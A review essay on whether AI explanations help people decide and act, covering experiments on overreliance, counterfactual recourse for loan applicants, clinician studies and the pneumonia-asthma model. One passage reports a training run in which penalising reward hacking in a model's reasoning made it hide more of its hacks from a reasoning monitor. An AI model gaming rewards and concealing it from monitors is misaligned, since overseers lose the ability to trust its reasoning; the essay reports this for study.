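When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. For example, many people would guess that lungs contain less water than skin.

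Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also roughly doubled actionability ratings, and people rated a wrong answer with an explanation far more actionable than a right answer without one. People who received an explanation were less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake. For wrong answers, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

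When there was no explanation, by contrast, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, and the difference between these effects was significant (*p* = .002). Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more sceptical overall.

The best display depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and people had responded to its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have answered 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both. The explanation would have helped by making people agree more often with a model that was usually right, though they would have scored 90% by always copying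 Theta's answer.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, so they benefited little from the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

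Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. So the lack of internal coherence alerted some readers, but people still accepted the wrong answer most of the time.

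The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones or only lower agreement. If models also contradict themselves when their answers are right, a reader who rejects every reply containing a contradiction would reject some right answers.

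### When the evidence is on the page

With links, readers have to click through and search another website for the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the display itself. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and participants could open the two documents it had used. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

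One group also saw reasons for the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw a placebo explanation that only restated the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
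| Verdict and certainty restated | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, and it made no significant difference whether the verdicts were correct. All three gaps are between 36 and 40 points, much wider than those in the other two experiments. Easy access to the evidence may be the reason, but everyone in the experiment had it, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Declining a verdict was also easier here, because people could ask for more research without deciding that the model was wrong.

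Almost everyone in the experiment opened at least one document. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading without measurably changing the decisions. This would usefully save time if the explanations summarized the documents accurately, but would be a risk otherwise.

The experiment also forms a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that treats plausibility and utility as separate qualities. The two differed in this experiment, where people found both kinds of real explanation more helpful than the placebic one but were no better at deciding which verdicts to use.

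An explanation can mislead even when it cites the evidence behind a decision. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, studied warnings about scam messages. A detector had correctly flagged each message as a likely scam, and a feature attribution method picked out the words behind its decision. GPT-5.2 then wrote three kinds of explanation. One ignored those words, another cited them as signs of a scam, and a third cited them but played down the danger, for example by describing a suspicious request as "routine account verification".

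The third kind, which An and colleagues call a grounding illusion, accurately reports which words influenced the detector but leads the reader away from its conclusion. People rated these explanations 3.66 on average for how well the evidence seemed to support them, but 3.14 for reasoning and 3.00 for helpfulness. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, though the three questions measure different things, so their averages are not strictly comparable. The evaluation covered 18 messages and collected ratings, not decisions about whether to trust a message. It does show that counting citations is a poor test of an explanation, because the sentence around a citation can reverse its meaning.

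### Changing the explanation with the user's trust

If one-sided reasons increase agreement with an AI, a developer could show them only to people who agree too rarely. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with lay people who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 cases, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

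Doctors' trust in the AI affected their next decision. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write a supporting explanation for every possible answer, right or wrong. Some participants always saw these explanations, some saw them only when their trust was below 5, and some never saw them. For high trust, the researchers tested counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons the AI might be mistaken. They showed these either always or only when trust was above 8.

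Srinivasan and Thomason added the rate of overreliance to the rate of underreliance. The sum falls only when the gap widens between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, so it measures how well they tell the two apart, not just how often they agree with the AI. Showing supporting explanations only when trust was low reduced the sum at those moments by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI. Showing counter-explanations only when trust was high reduced it at those moments by 19% to 36%. Both approaches also made final decisions more accurate.

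When doctors always saw supporting explanations, their diagnoses were less accurate than with no explanations. The researchers suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond to a supporting explanation. In a separate test with the science questions, a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when it came at moments of high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking" at moments of low trust did not help.

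Each group had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Explanations also affect later trust, so the moments of low trust in one group may come from different kinds of people than those in another. Randomly assigning an explanation at each moment would have made the comparison cleaner.

The method would also be hard to use at work, because few doctors learn the right diagnosis within seconds or want to rate their trust in the software after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough. They found similar benefits when they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model.

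### Training a model to write reasoning that looks right

Readers can take contradictions and unconvincing traces as warnings, but training can remove them. Kim and colleagues point out that developers tune language models on people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Palod and colleagues suspect that this kind of training also makes one-sided reasons so persuasive. Neither experiment compared models with and without this training.

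Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers.

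*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less. But features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention hacks less often, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a released model.

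Training changed the explanation but did not fix the fault, as with the film review classifier that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

Developers could avoid this by leaving the model's reasoning alone, but that would protect the people who monitor the model more than the people who use it. A company could still polish the summary that users see, and users would have no way of knowing what the summary left out.

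## Explanations that tell people what to change

Unlike the doctors and car buyers in the earlier experiments, a refused loan applicant can't overrule the AI. An explanation can still help by showing the applicant how to get a different answer next time.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals partly for this purpose. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and change future ones. For a person with features *x*, their method searches for an altered version *c* that minimises

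loss(*f*(*c*), *y*) + *d*(*x*, *c*),

where *f* is the model and *y* is the outcome the person wants. The loss is high as long as the model's output is far from *y*. The distance *d* adds up the changes, after dividing each one by how much that feature typically varies between people. The result is a similar case that the model would approve, but nothing in the formula ensures that the person could ever become that case.

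Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added this requirement. They call a change to the input an action, *a*, and solve

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

where *A*(*x*) is the set of actions that are feasible for that person. The solution is the cheapest feasible change that flips the decision. If there is no solution, the model gives that person no recourse. For linear models, their software can prove this, whereas a failed search for a counterfactual proves nothing.

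### A credit score with three features

Suppose a bank calculates

score = income in thousands of dollars + age − 10 × number of open loans

and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who is 30, earns $40,000 and has three open loans scores 40 + 30 − 30 = 40. The table shows three ways to gain the missing 10 points, with invented figures for the typical variation and for where the applicant ranks among all applicants.

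| Change | Typical variation | Distance | Change in rank | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years older | 12.5 years | 0.8 | | no |
| $10,000 more income | $10,000 | 1.0 | 40th to 60th percentile | yes |
| One loan fewer | 1 loan | 1.0 | 70th to 55th percentile | yes |

The nearest counterfactual is "you would have got the loan if you had been 40", which is true but useless because the applicant can't change their age. Ustun and colleagues would rule out changes in age and compare how difficult the other changes are. If difficulty is measured by the change in percentile rank, paying off one loan takes a change of 15 points and earning more takes 20, so paying off one loan is the easiest feasible action.

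### Setting the constraints and the costs

Some constraints apply to everyone. Nobody can get younger or lose a degree, and the number of loans must be a whole number. Other constraints depend on the person and are harder to write down. According to the research centre DFKI, researchers often score actionability as the share of counterfactuals that satisfy all the stated constraints. "Earn $10,000 more" would usually count as actionable by this measure, even for someone who has no way of earning it.

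The difficulty assigned to a change also depends on judgement. Ustun and colleagues suggest two measures based on rank. One is the largest change in percentile that any single feature needs, as in the example. The other treats changes as harder for people who already rank highly. It divides the share of people ranked above the applicant before the change by the share after it, then takes the logarithm. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile reduces that share from 50% to 45%, which scores log(50/45) = 0.11. Moving from the 90th to the 95th halves the share and scores log 2 = 0.69, more than six times as much. Both measures assume by default that all features are equally hard to change, though an expert can adjust this.

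Before they deploy a model, developers can check how hard it would be for people to change its decisions. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on records of 30,000 credit card holders. The models were almost equally accurate, but only some gave everyone recourse, meaning a way to change an unfavorable decision. The researchers traced the difference to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Nobody can undo a past default, so they suggest recording only recent defaults.

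In another test, they trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or over. The typical young adult refused by the first model had to move at least one feature by 14 percentile points, compared with 66 points for the second. An applicant refused by the second model could receive an accurate explanation and still have little chance of acting on it.

The smallest change that would reverse a decision can also be absurd. One list of changes that would get a 28-year-old applicant approved included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. The list is bad advice for the applicant, but it described the model correctly, so its incoherence is useful to the bank as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

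### When the advice flips the model but fails in life

In the formula, the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others. Suppose the applicant in the example sells a car to pay off the loan, and so loses delivery work that brought in $5,000 a year. The new score is 35 + 30 − 20 = 45, and the bank refuses again. Side effects can also help. If $5,000 of extra income let the applicant pay off a loan, the score would rise to 55, so a raise half the size of the one in the table would be enough.

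In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use a causal model, which specifies how a change in one feature affects the rest, to find the set of actions that takes the least effort. Lenders rarely have such a model. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. The later paper offers a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and finds actions that will probably succeed.

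Ustun and colleagues also define recourse for a fixed model, but banks update their models. If the bank raises its cut-off to 55 while the applicant is paying off the loan, a score of 50 is no longer enough. The advice could even become less useful to later applicants because earlier ones followed it. If many applicants close a loan only to pass the test, and are no more likely to repay than before, the number of open loans will predict repayment less well. A model retrained on the new data would then give that number less weight, so closing a loan would raise an applicant's score by less.

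Ustun and colleagues suggest recommending slightly more change than the model requires, because applicants may unknowingly change a feature the advice didn't mention. This margin would also protect against small updates to the model, but it makes the advice harder to follow.

Advice about the model can also mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, found that counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what causes what, although the explanations gave them no good reason to change them. Sokol and Flach warned about this mistake in their bank example.

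### Reasons without recourse

For about half a century, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to send a list of "principal reasons", and the federal consumer finance regulator recommends giving no more than four. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders typically choose these reasons with feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME.

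Such a list can be faithful and still useless to the applicant, because the feature that contributed most to the refusal may be age, which the applicant can't change. Cheon and colleagues instead calculate a responsiveness score, the share of a person's feasible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

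They then tested how often ordinary attributions highlight a responsive feature. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each refused applicant. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple linear model.

| Data | Could succeed by changing one feature | LIME named such a feature | SHAP named such a feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
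|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

All the percentages in the table are shares of refused applicants, so no list could score higher than the first column. The low figures for home equity loans are therefore only partly due to the attribution methods. In those data, 22.2% of refused applicants could do nothing to get approved, and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features at once. But even among the applicants who could have succeeded with one change, SHAP identified a suitable feature for only 55% and LIME for 18%.

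Leaving out features that people can't change helped in all three data sets, but it didn't solve the problem, because someone can change a feature without changing the decision.

A list of features also doesn't show which way each one would have to change, or by how much. In a version of the Give Me Credit data with exact amounts, a more complex model refused an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approved by changing their income only if it *fell* by at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME included even one feature that would reliably lead to approval if the applicant changed it far enough in the direction most people would expect.

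These applicants would probably read "monthly income" as advice to earn more, and anyone who acted on it would waste their effort. The list looks coherent because it leaves out the direction of the change, which makes no sense. A full counterfactual would reveal the problem. The lender could also prevent it by requiring that a higher income never lower the model's score.

Cheon and colleagues recommend listing only responsive features. By definition, changing any one of these can change the decision, but 59% of the refused home equity applicants would get no list. They suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators when a person's outcome can't change, and giving a warning when the person would need to change several features together.

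Withholding the explanation would be a mistake if applicants then didn't learn why they were refused. According to the same paper, US notices are also meant to reveal discrimination and errors in the data. If a bank refuses an applicant because of age, the applicant can't change their age but may be able to challenge the refusal. A notice that listed only responsive features would leave out the grounds for that challenge. Lenders could avoid this conflict by giving the main reasons for the refusal and, separately, any changes that would lead to approval.

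### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues developed their proposal with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in mind. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted that law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

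That is close to a counterfactual explanation. However, the court was concerned with whether people can understand and contest a decision, and it did not say the person must be able to make the change. "You would have got the loan if you had been 40" might well satisfy this part of the ruling, and it could help someone contest a decision based on age. If the company that made the assessment considers the information a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

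Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions in areas the Act classes as high-risk. Cheon and colleagues argue that laws of this kind don't specify enough about what an explanation should contain. For example, under both the US and European rules, a company can give an applicant reasons that are true and understandable but that the applicant can't act on.

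### What people prefer and what they achieve

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) draw on theories of justice to argue that actionability is a primary need of people affected by AI decisions. But most experiments have measured people's opinions of the advice in actionable explanations, and few have measured whether the advice gets them a better result.

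In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) tested whether people want to be told how to meet the conditions for a different decision. In one of their 15 scenarios, a bank refuses Evan, who earns $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000. A counterfactual explanation gives only the threshold. A directive explanation adds a step, either specific ("pay off your car loan") or general ("reduce your total debt"). The 54 participants put the specific kind first in 49% of their rankings, the general kind in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%.

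Preferences varied between scenarios. When a loan was refused because of low income, many participants found advice to change jobs or find a second one condescending. One wrote that getting a better job "is easier said than done". Participants ranked the explanations in the role of loan officers choosing what to tell a customer, and real applicants might have chosen differently. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), which introduces a questionnaire for rating actionability, found that people's roles significantly affected their ratings.

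Counterfactuals are popular even when they teach people little. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactuals, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4". Others saw causal explanations ("because he drank 4 units"), and the rest saw only the app's verdict. Everyone then predicted the app's verdicts on new cases without help.

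| | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 |

Across both phases, counterfactuals led to significantly more correct predictions than the verdict alone, but not significantly more than causal explanations. Yet people found counterfactuals significantly more satisfying than causal explanations, and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals. A developer who used satisfaction to measure understanding would overestimate the advantage of counterfactuals over causal explanations.

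People also predicted better when the feature they had to consider had two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than when it had many, such as weight. "Change your credit rating from bad to good" may therefore be easier to understand than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6", though the experiment didn't test whether it would be easier to act on.

Predicting a system's output is also different from making a decision. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used the same kind of task. Counterfactuals again helped people predict the AI no better than causal explanations did, but they improved people's own decisions more.

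#### Would people follow the advice?

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption behind the cost formula, that people prefer smaller changes. They recruited 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one. Each participant received a refusal and five plans for getting approved. The researchers based the plans on each participant's own profile. Earlier experiments, including Kirfel and Liefgreen's on changeable features, had not done this.

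People were most willing to act on the plans with the smallest changes, but among the other plans, the size of the change made no difference. The plan with the smallest change may therefore have an advantage, but ranking the others by size of change is little help in predicting what people would do.

The plans were unusually demanding, and this may have affected the results. They could involve a promotion, a master's degree or work experience abroad. The hidden rule rejected any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income, so the obvious remedy was to ask for a smaller loan, but the plans could not change the loan size. Participants also only reported what they would do.

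#### A test of reapplying

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) measured the results of participants' choices. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. A linear model had scored each student on four skills. Participants chose up to four courses, each of which improved one skill, and earned a bonus if the student would now succeed, with a larger bonus if the student could reapply sooner.

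Some refusal letters gave a counterfactual, a set of skill levels that would have been enough. Others gave reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. The model had no information about the course timetable. Some students could fit the recommended courses into two semesters. Others needed three, although a different selection would have fitted into two.

The first experiment compared reason codes with one counterfactual, and the third compared them with two. Each included about 100 people, and everyone saw both kinds of letter.

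| | Succeeded | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

A single counterfactual did not make success more likely, and it delayed students by almost half a semester when it conflicted with the timetable. Most participants chose the courses it listed. With reason codes, they more often looked for a combination that would suit the student. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 points, but students were still delayed if neither fitted the timetable.

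About three quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals, mostly because they were specific. Their specificity also caused delays, because people followed exact instructions that ignored the student's circumstances. The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of each skill's importance. Again, 76% preferred the chart, although it did not improve the success rate and led to slightly slower plans than reason codes when there was a timetable conflict.

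The results do not show that the lists US lenders send are useful. Students could improve all four skills in this experiment, whereas a list headed by age would not have helped. The reason codes also ranked the skills by their actual weights in the model. Participants were planning for imaginary students, and taking a course always raised a skill by exactly one level. Real applicants know their own circumstances better than a counsellor does, which might make them less likely to follow unsuitable advice, but they also have to carry out the plan.

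### Evidence from real borrowers

The nearest field evidence concerns credit scores. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received quarterly emails saying they could see their FICO Score, a widely used US credit score, on the lender's website. These borrowers made significantly fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so the information may have corrected some people's optimism.

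This is much stronger evidence about behaviour than the laboratory experiments, because the borrowers were managing their own debts and the researchers could observe their payments. But it is weaker evidence about explanations, because the borrowers were not responding to a refusal and the emails announced a score without giving the reasons for a decision or the changes that would reverse it. Regular emails from a lender may also have reminded some people to pay on time, whether or not they looked at their score.

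The experiment therefore shows that feedback about a score can change what people do, but not that a counterfactual or a list of reasons would have any further effect. A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to different kinds of notice and recording how many later got a loan. The lender would also need to record how many repaid it, because an applicant can meet the model's criteria without becoming better able to afford the debt.

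## Interviews and cases from practice

Experiments usually limit people to a few choices, such as accepting or rejecting an AI's answer. At work, a doctor can also phone a colleague, examine the patient again or stop using the software. Researchers learn about such actions by interviewing people, watching them work and studying single cases. This evidence can show what people need from explanations and how an explanation could help or harm. It can't show how often explanations help or harm, or what people would have decided without them.

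### A catalogue of actions

Mansi and colleagues built their catalogue from interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI to choose drug doses for a patient, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant saw a mock-up screen with non-working buttons and described what they would expect from it and do with it. The researchers identified 60 kinds of action, sorted them into three groups, and identified 12 kinds of information that the actions relied on.

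| Group | Kinds | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the AI | 13 | 200 | correct an error, ask for more information |
| External actions | 17 | 270 | phone a pharmacist, stop using the system |
| Mental state actions | 30 | 2,190 | compare the output with other knowledge, set expectations about an outcome |

Mental state actions, which are changes in what someone thinks, feels or intends, made up 82% of the mentions. Mansi and colleagues conclude that evaluations of explanations have neglected them. However, the participants were thinking aloud about a screen that didn't respond, so thinking was most of what they could do.

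One doctor said their action would be to trust the application more, but had doubts about this answer and added, "I know that's not an active verb." The argument for counting changes of belief as actions is that they can lead to visible ones. Another doctor would have used information about the model's variables to think of other treatments for a patient who had not tolerated the drug gabapentin. Two more described getting frustrated by incorrect justifications and deciding not to use the system.

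Greater trust is weaker evidence that an explanation is actionable than a doctor thinking of another treatment, because even a placebic explanation, which gives the doctor no useful information, can increase trust. It makes more sense to use trust to predict what the doctor will do later. A doctor who trusts the software more should accept more of the doses it recommends or check fewer of them. Researchers can observe both, and can find out whether the doses were right.

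One doctor's comments suggest how coherence could affect how much a doctor uses a model. The doctor would use the model more if its creators had assumed the right medical approach, because it would then follow "the same line as what I would do". Wrong assumptions would not matter to this doctor if the model still gave the right answer and matched the doctor's thinking.

The participants most often asked for material from sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines, research papers and state teaching standards. They wanted to compare the AI's output with these sources, whether or not the AI had used them. The interviews can't show whether they would have checked the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, most people never clicked on a source.

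#### Writing a testable prediction

Designers can use the catalogue to state in advance what an explanation should lead people to do. They choose a kind of information and an action from the lists, then specify who should take the action and which group to compare them with. For example, the designers of the dosing software might predict that doctors who learn which variables the model left out will phone a pharmacist about more doses than doctors who see only the recommendation.

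Suppose the software recommends 100 doses, ten of them wrong. Doctors phone to ask about ten doses without the explanation and 20 with it, so the prediction is correct. But if the calls catch five wrong doses in both cases, the explanation has only created more work. The catalogue lists actions without grading them, so designers also need to predict whether the action improves the result.

Designers can also learn from a wrong prediction about what users will do. Mansi and colleagues imagine designers who expect a risk score to change which reports a child welfare worker investigates. If workers instead want to consult a colleague or explain the decision to someone else, the designers could change the display to support that.

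The interview participants also did not distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the screen, which is a problem when asking people about explanations. If a welfare worker complains that "the system" doesn't fit the way they work, designers might change the model when the fault is in the display. Questionnaires could have the same problem, because someone who rates an explanation highly may be rating the software as a whole.

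### Negotiating with advice on sepsis

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a working model that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Clinicians treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it estimates from past records which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives patients the best chance of survival, and recommends that combination.

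Each clinician thought aloud while treating four real past patients in a simulation. They had no AI for the first patient and a written AI recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the features that had put the patient in a particular group. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, which showed the model's score for each treatment and how often clinicians had chosen that treatment.

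On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation alone. The displays always came in the same order, so getting used to the AI may explain some of the increase. The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Each figure comes from only 24 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

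The recordings were more informative than the percentages. Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of responding to the AI:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | never changed a decision because of the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | followed some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | either followed the AI completely or decided alone |
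| Trust | 2 | accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Each clinician saw only three recommendations, so one who happened to disagree with all three would look like someone who ignores AI. The patterns describe what clinicians did with these patients and may not reflect stable habits.

The usual measures of reliance classify negotiation inconsistently. One clinician thought a recommended vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. This counts as rejecting the advice if researchers require a complete match, but as following it if they accept a partial one. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, but they couldn't test this because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for each patient.

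#### When the advice clashed with training

Sepsis guidelines recommend fluids first, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Yet some research suggests that giving vasopressors early could help. The clinicians had no way to tell whether the model had found something useful or made a mistake.

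The SHAP chart may have accurately shown how the model assigned the patient to a group, but it didn't show why the model recommended a particular treatment for that group. One clinician asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, would be a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors. Finding no answer, the clinician rejected the advice.

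The chart of alternatives sometimes had the opposite effect. It led one clinician to give fluids instead of a vasopressor, partly because few clinicians had chosen vasopressors for similar patients. A popular treatment may look sensible without being the best one, and other clinicians worried that such a chart would teach beginners common mistakes.

One clinician suggested proving the AI's worth by showing that it matched the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time. Such an AI could save the clinician from being woken at night, but it would also reproduce any bad habits in the clinician's decisions.

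Some clinicians found disagreement with the AI useful because it prompted them to look for more evidence. Eleven said a helpful next step would be a bedside assessment, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. One would do both before deciding if the AI disagreed about how much fluid to give. The simulation didn't allow these assessments, so a study that recorded only the final treatment would have missed what may be the AI's most useful effect.

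### Tools in daily use

Evidence from tools in daily use is limited, and little of it concerns explanations. Sivaraman and colleagues cite research showing that early warning systems for sepsis installed in hospitals are generally accurate but have tended not to change treatments or patients' outcomes. The researchers suggest that these systems may fail when they don't provide information that is both new and actionable.

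Clinicians have accepted some systems, including Sepsis Watch and TREWS, at the hospitals that use them. Sivaraman and colleagues offer several possible reasons: developers could check the warnings against known diagnoses, the systems helped staff coordinate care, and sceptical clinicians could easily ignore them. None of these reasons depends on the explanations. Studies of other deployed tools found that clinicians resented the extra work, particularly when a tool did not complement their expertise.

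There is even less evidence on child welfare. Mansi and colleagues base their example on a deployed screening tool, but only to illustrate the catalogue. They did not observe the people who use the tool.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project that produced the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The project aimed to predict which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network had a 0.86 chance of rating a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

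The researchers also tested a less accurate program that wrote its model as readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records estimates their risk at 5%. If the hospital treats everyone with a risk below 6% as an outpatient, it will send these patients home, and their risk will rise to 20%.

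Caruana and colleagues call the rule counterintuitive but don't say who first noticed it. The rule conflicted with medical knowledge, which showed that something was wrong, and the way hospitals treated asthma explained the conflict. The team could then tell that the pattern was real but unsuitable for deciding whom to admit.

The discovery also led the team to reject the neural networks, although nobody had seen the asthma rule in them. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it from the same records. They knew several ways to correct it, but could not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have died less often because they received more intensive treatment, and the networks might have learned to rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct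 it by changing a single weight.

This case is unusually good evidence that an explanation can be actionable, because the explanation changed a real decision about which model to use. The evidence that it prevented deaths is indirect, since nobody tested the rejected networks on patients.

#### Inspecting a whole model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read. In simplified form, it calculates

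log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*),

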